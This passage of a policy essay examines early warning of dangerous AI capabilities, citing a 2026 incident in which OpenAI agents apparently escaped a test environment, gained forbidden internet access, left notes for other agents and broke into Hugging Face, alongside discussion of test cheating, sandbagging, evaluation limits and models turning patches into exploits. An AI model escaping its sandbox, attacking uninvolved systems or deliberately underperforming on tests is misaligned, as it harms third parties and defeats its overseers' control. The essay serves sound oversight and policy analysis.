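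| 11–16 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion and announces it | Hugging Face, which can tell that AI agents did it but does not name their owner |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the break-in | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Identifying the attacker therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and four from Hugging Face's announcement. For most of that time, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack without knowing who was responsible, while OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but did not know that they had attacked anyone. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies' teams made contact.

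The incident counts as a sign partly because it confirmed a test result. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. OpenAI concluded that these abilities carry over to real systems. The incident was also evidence of what models do when nobody has told them to attack, which a capability score does not measure. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known case of models escaping a test environment and hacking another company. No human directed them, and the damage was small enough to leave time for a response.

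The best evidence for Easterly's view is probably what other companies found afterwards. Anthropic reviewed its recent cybersecurity evaluations and found three similar instances, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but nobody looked for it until another company's accident prompted them to. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

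The earliest failure, however, happened within one company, OpenAI, which employed both the team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May and the people who handled the outage in July. The May observations came about six weeks before the break-in, which was ample time to act. A government council that met in June would have learned of them only if OpenAI's own leaders had understood them.

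Outsiders have since had trouble getting the full story. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that leaders of other AI companies were publicly asking for an explanation. OpenAI later commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the missed signs of May and June and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened.

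### Three proposals for assembling the signs

The idea of a government warning system for AI predates this incident. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, for example, starts from the capability evaluations that companies already run. The 2026 proposals give more detail about who would take part.

Easterly wants the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council, where technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The council would ask what would be the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence, and what the government should do now if that explanation were true. Each meeting would produce a classified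 assessment that sets out the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and concrete steps.

The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or bring the gravest risks to the president. This addresses the commission's complaint that nobody was in charge. Easterly thinks the council needs no new agency or law, because CISA brought rival companies together to share threat information when she ran the agency. She says that effort was imperfect and lacked a regular schedule and a link to decisions.

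Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is more concerned with classified information. Her paper *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre with its own secure buildings, classified computers and staff with security clearances. She would start with biological risks because biological attacks are rare and the relevant intelligence is highly classified, whereas cyberattacks are common and organisations already have ways of sharing information about them. A company deciding which questions its model should refuse may not know what real weapons programmes are trying to find out. The centre would share that information with cleared company staff, run classified tests of models and give companies a regular channel for reporting suspicious users.

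Rosen and Covino would put the hub for information about AI risks inside the government, at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The ODNI would combine its classified intelligence with what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) learns from companies and independent testers. It would also draw up indicators that show when AI capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, and officials would link each indicator to a response, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated defence.

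| | Easterly's council | Hersman's fusion centre | Rosen and Covino's federal hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies share | Incidents, near misses and new capabilities | Capability findings, high-risk prompts and outputs, and signs of misuse or foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs | Risk reports and test results, through CAISI |
| Government shares | Intelligence on foreign developers, including Chinese ones | Classified intelligence on weapons threats | Classified threat intelligence, through the ODNI |
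| Who receives the result | A senior White House official | Cleared staff in companies and agencies | CISA and other agencies that defend networks, federal AI officers and industry |
| Who decides | That official, or the president | Companies and government govern the centre together, but it has no power to order a response | Officials agree on triggers in advance with the National Security Council |

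Easterly's design has the shortest path from evidence to decision. It resembles the Watch Committee of 1950, which also met weekly, except that some of its members would be judging their own products. A weekly meeting suits strategic warning, but it would have done little to shorten the four days it took to link OpenAI's agents to an attack that was already public. To make the link sooner, the two companies' security teams needed a direct line to each other.

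Hersman's centre and the federal hub both draw on the reforms that followed 2001. A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center, as the Center for Public Integrity records, and Hersman models her centre on the National Counterterrorism Center. But the 9/11 Commission wanted that body to plan operations as well as analyse intelligence. Hersman's would only analyse, test and warn, so there could still be nobody responsible for acting on a warning about a new biological capability. The federal hub's prearranged responses handle this better on paper, but the hub relies on CAISI for information about the companies. According to CNAS, CAISI had about $10 million a year in July 2026, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026)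 reports that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds were still urging the administration to require independent testing and federal safety standards.

An essay on an online forum applies warning methods to AI benchmarks more explicitly than any of these proposals. It treats rising scores on software-engineering tests as indicators that AI systems will be able to improve themselves, and compares policymakers who fail to connect them with the officials of 1941 and 2001. It also argues that analysts should challenge the assumption that progress will be slow enough for oversight to keep up. That is sound warning practice, but the evidence is thin. The essay does not show that a given coding score predicts whether a system can do AI research, and it gives no calculation for its estimate that most leading AI research could become autonomous between 2027 and 2030.

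### Would the signs have been clear at the time?

The 9/11 Commission began its chapter on foresight by recalling Wohlstetter's point that signals are easier to pick out after the event. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of reported threats. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

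OpenAI's staff also had trouble telling warning signs from noise, because models often cheat on tests. According to CNAS, METR found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. When an agent left notes for other agents in May, it may have looked like another example. Axios reports that OpenAI accepts, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

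This defence works less well for the most obvious signs. If the rules of a test forbid internet access and an agent gets it anyway, staff can recognise the breach without knowing what will follow. OpenAI could have decided beforehand that any such breach would stop the test, and an indicator chosen in advance does not depend on hindsight. Some of the tests stopped under this rule would have turned out to be harmless.

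Hindsight is a more serious problem for Easterly's council, which would look each week for the most dangerous story consistent with the evidence. With enough weak signals, it could always find an alarming one, and Grabo warned that analysts who keep reporting the worst case lose their audience. The 9/11 Commission found that after 2001 officials relayed practically every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president. Easterly's requirement that each assessment include the evidence against a scenario would help, provided the council was willing to conclude in some weeks that no action was needed.

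Imagining the danger is not enough either. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but the president would have to approve rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for getting that approval. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

### Would companies share less?

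A company that reports a danger may give the government a reason to restrict its product. Government agencies also had poor incentives to share information before 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that sharing it could bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties, while nobody risked punishment for withholding it. AI companies are in a similar position. Hersman points out that a company may break export-control law by passing on findings related to weapons, which makes silence safer. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. An article in Lawfare warns that unless the government builds up its capacity to respond, a crackdown may be its only option when the next jump in capabilities comes.

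Companies have continued to disclose incidents so far. Anthropic disclosed its three cases even though the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. But these incidents involved outside systems, and a company has little hope of hiding such incidents for long. CNAS reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that companies are under less pressure to reveal incidents that stay within their own systems. OpenAI's early signs mostly stayed within its own systems, and the public learned of them only because the later break-in had a victim.

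Hersman would encourage companies to share information by protecting those that do. Legal safe harbours would reduce their liability, and firewalls would stop the government from using what they shared for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Companies would probably report more under these terms, but officials could not use a report to punish a company, even if it revealed that the company had been reckless.

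CNAS favours requiring companies to report serious incidents, including those that involve internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would require companies to disclose significant risks and incidents. A legal duty means companies can't choose to stay silent, but it works only if they recognise that they have something to report. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and decided that the evaluation could continue, so they might well have concluded that there was no incident to report. CNAS therefore also wants companies to report on their monitoring systems, so that the government can judge whether the companies would notice a serious incident.

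## The view that capability tests cannot be relied on for warning

Company thresholds and government warning centres are both based on the assumption that signs of a dangerous ability will appear before the ability does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody can count on this. They want developers to keep running capability tests, but not to rely on them as the main way of keeping AI safe.

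### What a test can establish

When a model breaks into a server in a test, the result sets a lower bound on the model's ability. Security measures must be strong enough to cope with what the model has shown it can do, but nobody can say how much stronger they should be.

Even a lower bound on a model's ability can be hard to apply to real attacks. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. But attackers don't pick their tasks from that set, and a real network may have routes of attack that the test left out.

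A model that fails a test may still have the capability, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out its best performance. Better tools alone raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one set of software flaws from 5% to 71%. Models can also pick up skills from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every part of an attack might still learn enough along the way to carry it out.

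Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could, in principle, show whether people can misuse a current model. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, which may be less than everything it can do, so they can succeed if they are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. A developer can give testers an advantage by providing a version without safety training and letting them train it further. That advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, and it is smaller against a state than against amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall well short of this standard.

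They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might use abilities no tester has found. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes bring out a hidden skill by training the model on worked examples, but only if people already have such examples. No one has examples of a type of software flaw that only the model has discovered.

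### When the precursor appears

Forecasting the next model's abilities is harder still, because it doesn't exist yet and testers have to infer them from those of current models, usually by looking for precursor capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways this could turn out. The table illustrates them with invented figures for a developer that tests at 8 units of effective compute and again at 32.

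| Case | Precursor appears | Dangerous ability appears | Test at 8 units finds | Test at 32 units finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The precursor appears in time | 10 units | 60 units | Neither | The precursor only |
| The gap is shorter than the interval between tests | 10 units | 25 units | Neither | Both |
| Precursor and danger appear together | 30 units | 30 units | Neither | Both |

Developers design safety buffers for the case in which the precursor appears in time. The developer finds it at 32 units and can strengthen its safeguards before the model reaches 60. When the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests, the precursor appears but no test finds it in time. More frequent testing would solve this problem, since a test at 15 units would have found the precursor. When the two abilities appear together, no testing schedule helps,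 because a test at 29 units finds neither and a test at 31 finds both.

A precursor ability could appear at the same time as the dangerous ability it is meant to warn of, if the same change produces both. For example, a new elicitation method might suddenly improve a model's performance on both the precursor task and the dangerous one. The precursor might also never appear, because the model develops the dangerous ability in another way.

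After the test at 8 units, the developer can't tell which of these cases applies. If the test at 32 units finds both abilities, the developer still can't tell whether it missed a warning or there was never one to find.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists seven assumptions behind forecasts of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of these. A company that reports honestly can keep track of the computation, data and algorithms that go into its models, and some abilities come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But they know of no rigorous way to show that a precursor ability must come before a dangerous one, or to measure the gap between the two in advance. A long record of accurate forecasts might make up for the lack of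 theory, but models may become dangerous within a few generations, before anyone can build such a record.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. They believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so the rule would probably halt work on any system that regulators considered high-risk.

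Barnett and Thiergart's argument is most convincing against people who treat a reassuring test result as proof of safety. It is weaker against using tests as a warning system because, as Grabo argued, a warning can be useful even when the danger is unlikely. A precursor that usually, but not always, appears before the danger would still usually give developers some time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test can show the latest point at which developers must act, but they object to waiting until then.

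### Dangers nobody thought to test for

Testers also have to know which dangers to look for. A model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological threat that no human expert has considered, and nobody would have written a test for it. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to grow as models improve. A system that can learn new skills by itself has no fixed set of abilities to test. If AI systems do most AI research, human testers may not understand the work well enough to know what to check.

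The Hugging Face incident partly illustrates the problem. OpenAI had cyberattacks on its list of dangers and was measuring its models' hacking skills at the time, but it had not prepared for the models to use those skills against an uninvolved company during the test.

If the danger is misuse, a developer that finds a dangerous ability after training can still keep the model from the public. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that if the model itself may cause harm, training it and using it inside the company can already be dangerous. The break-in supports their warning. OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind it, so a test before release would have come too late.

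### Betts on why intelligence failures are inevitable

Scholars of strategic intelligence had a similar argument in the 1970s. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that no reorganisation could prevent intelligence failures. He thought many of the causes were dilemmas, in which reducing one kind of error increases another.

Two crises a year apart illustrate his point. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Officials had disregarded the available warning signs because finished intelligence assessments played down the possibility of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a US Senate committee, decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis. An agency that responds to the 1973 failure by giving more weight to raw reports makes a failure like that of 1974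 more likely.

Better procedures can bring more reports to more people, but they can't settle what an ambiguous report means. A division moving towards a border may be preparing for an exercise or an attack, and ten more sightings of it may not show which. Careful analysts then qualify their judgements, which lets leaders keep believing what they already believed. Betts attributes major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

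He was also sceptical of the usual remedies. One is to assume the worst, but this produces false alarms. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Another remedy is to give dissenting experts an equal hearing. This strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and leaders who aren't experts struggle to choose between them.

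Reorganisation has a poor record too. After the 1973 war, proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence included a special adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central unit for evaluating intelligence. The United States already had equivalents of all three, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Betts adds that reforms tend to decay once the failure that prompted them has passed. Three decades later, he still held that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, which he called the "awful truth", and he advised reformers to make small changes because improving one part of the system damages others (Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

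Betts's point about ambiguity applies to AI mainly when a model fails a test. The model may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may be deliberately underperforming, and a low score doesn't show which. Testers can rule out some explanations by changing the prompts or training the model further. Repeated success leaves much less doubt about the ability, though how much harm it could cause outside the test may still be uncertain.

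His point about decay applies less well to AI. Developers dropped the fixed testing intervals that their early policies had set, but they did so openly and gave reasons, and Anthropic added outside review.

A correct military warning can also look false, because an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. AI developers mostly escape this problem, since publishing a test result doesn't change a model's abilities. But if a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, critics can still say the danger was never real.

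False alarms are also a problem for Barnett and Thiergart's advice. Because tests miss some abilities, the two want developers to set red lines much lower than reliable tests would require. They say that when a model crosses one, development should stop until the developer has a principled argument that continuing is safe. Lower red lines will catch more of the dangerous models, but they will also stop harmless ones. Barnett and Thiergart expect companies to look for quick fixes, or to dismiss an alarm by arguing that the science of testing is young. Elazar's experience suggests that a few false alarms would make such excuses more persuasive.

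AI may be harder in one respect than any case Betts considered. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a significant failure. Analysts who believe this can keep looking for better ways to find those signals. But if a dangerous AI ability appears at the same time as its precursor, there may be no earlier signal to find.

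### Choosing which unlikely threats to prepare for

Davis (2003) accepted that some surprise is inevitable but argued that analysts can still help officials decide, before any specific sign of danger appears, which of many plausible threats to prepare for. He quotes Paul Wolfowitz, then the US deputy defence secretary, who wanted help deciding "which seemingly unlikely threats to pay serious attention to".

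Analysts can't study every such threat in depth. Davis would choose mainly by potential damage, not likelihood, and would begin by asking officials which developments they feared most. The National Intelligence University's principles of warning also include focusing on possibilities over probabilities. Davis considers analysts' overall record on specific predictions respectable, but he blames the emphasis on such predictions for some of the best-known warning failures. In September 1962, US analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not place nuclear weapons in Cuba, partly because they did not know how badly informed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was about American warnings.

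To keep this work from becoming worst-case speculation, Davis sets out a series of questions. He imagines a friendly government that analysts consider safe because its army is loyal. The analysts should ask what else might decide its fate, such as public anger about the economy. They should then look for evidence that this factor is getting worse and identify events that could set off a crisis, such as a breakdown in food distribution. Finally, they should list the signs they would expect to see first, which in this example include the tone of church sermons and the price of rice.

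Analysts could ask the same questions about the belief that amateurs can't make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills. They would ask what might replace those skills, perhaps a model that guides each step or a commercial laboratory that does the work for a fee. One early sign would be novices starting to complete procedures they had failed in earlier trials. Davis's method still uses indicators, but officials can begin preparing before any of them appears.

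*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, applies similar thinking to technology. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The surprise may be in the timing, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years before US intelligence expected it. It may also be in how fast a technology spreads, or in its effects decades later.

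Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest risk may come from failing to anticipate how people will use a technology and how it will affect society over time, even if forecasters predict the technology itself. Hobbyists bought small quadcopter drones to take photographs, and soldiers in Ukraine later used them to direct artillery and drop grenades. A test of what a drone could do would not have revealed every use people would find for it, which supports the worry about untested dangers.

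They agree that nobody can eliminate surprise, but they are more hopeful about the evidence than Barnett and Thiergart. They think academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and the hard part is telling which ones matter. Their main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked US policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but it did not surprise most AI researchers. Officials had too little contact with those researchers. China watchers had also failed to imagine that Chinese engineers might get around a shortage of advanced chips by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had.

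DeepSeek is a good example of a case where signs were visible but the people who needed to see them missed them. It is a less useful example for abilities that appear inside a company during training, because outsiders won't find those in a patent or a published paper.

Betts doubted some of the remedies that Langan Riekhof and Lin propose. They want governments to appoint a permanent devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but Betts counted devil's advocacy among the solutions that are impractical or create new problems. Their devil's advocate would challenge not only analysts but also policymakers, pressing them to prepare for events that seem unlikely. This could be worthwhile even if it persuades nobody, provided officials write a contingency plan. Langan Riekhof and Lin value preparation over prediction, and they also recommend rehearsing responses and setting up trusted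 channels for informing the public.

### Preparing without a prediction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that still work when someone has a dangerous model and wants to use it.

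In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that restricting access to the best models gains at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. A country that relies on restrictions alone will be badly exposed when they fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also contrasts changing how companies develop and release AI with adapting society to it.

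Computer security is their main precedent. On the early internet, malicious programs called worms spread from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes faster and paying people who reported flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Defenders also adopted automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match, although attackers could use the same tools.

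Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate defenses against biological attacks on the steps that come after someone has obtained information. Suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these controls. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on a warning from a capability test.

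Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the move to a safer internet was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. Improving their defences takes money, new laws and cooperation between many organisations, which the US government has struggled to provide. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, which they think makes it tempting even where it works less well.

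Resilience offers less protection against the dangers that worry Barnett and Thiergart most. Screening DNA orders helps only if the screeners can recognise a dangerous sequence, so a new kind of threat might get through. A capable model acting on its own could look for weaknesses that defenders had missed. Some harms may be too large for a society to recover from, however well it has prepared.

### Deciding what to prepare for

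No government can prepare for everything. An official has to choose between protecting hospital networks and screening DNA orders, just as Davis's homeowner has to decide how much to spend on flood insurance and how much on fire insurance. The official can make some of these choices without a forecast about AI, by asking which failures would do the most damage and which systems already have known weaknesses. For example, a hospital that runs outdated software needs to update it regardless of what the next model can do.

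More specialised defences are harder to choose this way, because ranking threats by potential damage alone does not show which are becoming easier to cause. Supporters of resilience recognise this. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes building early warning systems among the government's tasks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a biosecurity plan from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, maps the threats and evaluates the risks from biological AI systems before it turns to prevention, detection and response.

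Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test AI agents regularly on long, open-ended research tasks, partly to get early warning of systems that can automate AI research. They hope these tests will probe the upper bounds of AI's abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart think those bounds are impossible to establish. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. On Barnett and Thiergart's view, the rejections show only that those agents failed under those conditions.

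A lower bound is often enough, however, for deciding what to prepare for. If a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, officials have good reason to give hospitals higher priority. If the model fails the test, they can leave that priority unchanged. Barnett and Thiergart themselves count helping society prepare among the proper uses of capability tests. A company deciding whether to release a model relies much more on the model's failures in tests, because its case for release is that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

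## Whether warning comes early enough to respond

An official who prepares without a forecast can start at any time. One who waits for a test result has only the lead time, the time between a usable warning and the arrival of the dangerous capability. It depends on how far below the dangerous level the developer set its alert, how fast models improve, how often testers examine them, and how long the results take to reach the people who must act. In the worst case:

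lead time = (safety buffer in doublings × doubling time) − test interval − reporting delay

The doublings are of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 16-hour hacking tasks, and sets the alert level at four hours. The buffer is then two doublings, from four hours to eight and from eight to 16. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy was a multiple of effective compute, which doesn't convert directly into doublings of time horizon.

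The formula subtracts the whole test interval because a model may cross the alert level the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. A warning is useful only if the remaining lead time is longer than the response time, which is how long it takes to put adequate safeguards or defences in place.

This example assumes that the developer tests every six months and needs another month to report the result. If time horizons double every eight months, a model takes 16 months to cross the buffer. Testing and reporting take seven of those months, which leaves nine months to respond. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model crosses the buffer in 9.4 months, which leaves only 2.4 months to respond. The doubling time is about 40% shorter, but the time to respond shrinks by almost three-quarters because testing and reporting still take seven months. If the doubling time is 3.5 months,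 there is no time left to respond.

A developer that happened to test just after the model passed the alert level would have 8.4 months of warning at the faster rate. Developers can't count on that timing, but monthly testing raises the worst case from 2.4 months to 7.4. Each extra doubling in the buffer adds 4.7 months, but the alert then goes off for weaker models, many of them harmless. The formula assumes steady growth, and a model that jumps ahead of the trend could use up much of the buffer in one release.

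A month is a realistic delay for reporting evaluation results. The research group METR describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff connect the model to suitable tools, adjust the set-up on a small group of tasks, and then run the model six times on each task in a larger group, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs could in theory be finished in a day, but equipment breaks down, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. In early May 2026, it still had no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April.

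### Where the doubling times come from

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated both rates in the example and explains its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The method starts with a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. To set each task's length, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

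AISI then runs a model on the tasks and estimates the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. The doubling time is how long that curve takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

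METR uses a similar method on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons for software work have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks and get similar rates, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain either rate.

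Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a somewhat slower rate. AI's hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

METR's estimate of the rate also changed when it revised its tests in January 2026, adding longer tasks, dropping some flawed ones and moving to new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both figures cover the same period, so the difference comes from the measurement, not from a change in the speed of progress. The table applies each estimate to the example.

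| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time | Worst-case lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 9 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| METR's first set of tasks, since 2023 | Software | 165 days | 3.8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2023 | Software | 131 days | 1.6 months |
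| METR's results as AISI analyses them, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 1.4 months |

Apart from the oldest AISI estimate, these doubling times differ by about six weeks at most, but the longest lead time is three times the shortest. The measurements aren't precise enough for a developer to plan its safeguards around any one estimate.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Long tasks matter most for warning but have the least data. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and its longest task took 12 hours. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them, as it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

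AISI's estimate also rests on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. In the example, that range gives 1.2 to 3 months of lead time.

An error in one model's score can reduce warning time more than an error in the trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times its best estimate. If the true time horizon were at that upper end, the model would be 1.2 doublings ahead of the best estimate. That would use up more than half of a two-doubling buffer, and at the faster rate, AI progress would cover the rest in under four months. Testing and reporting can take seven months, so the warning could come after a model already has the dangerous capability.

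AISI also limits the models it tests to simple tools and 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. These limits make models from different dates comparable, but the results understate what the models can do. On its larger simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. An attacker with a large budget may therefore be able to do much more than the published time horizon suggests.

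However, the targets in these tests are easier than many real ones. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A 16-hour time horizon in the test may correspond to a much shorter one against a well-run bank, which would give the developer more time than the formula suggests. The developer might have less time if the target is a small clinic with outdated software.

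Later estimates are hard to make because the tasks have become too easy for the best models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's earlier trends, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. METR has warned since May that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

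*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on it, and they could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. Tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, which would leave about a week of lead time in the example.

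Evidence from the autumn shows that progress continued, but not how fast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171. Index points do not convert into doublings of the time horizon, so these scores cannot be used in the formula.

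### How long a response takes

Software makers can respond quickly if they get a capable model before attackers do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it privately to find and fix flaws in their own products, and they might have needed only a few weeks.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. An effort like April's would fit into 2.4 months, although Mozilla warns in *The zero-days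 are numbered* that other teams may have to put everything else aside to do it.

A fix to the source code protects users only once they install the update. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, because some users are slow to update. But attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, then attack anyone who hasn't updated, although this used to require scarce expertise.

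Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, without human help, produced eight working exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw) from 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

By October, attackers no longer needed access to a restricted model to do this. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Even users who installed every update on the day it came out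 would have been exposed to these attacks for a time.

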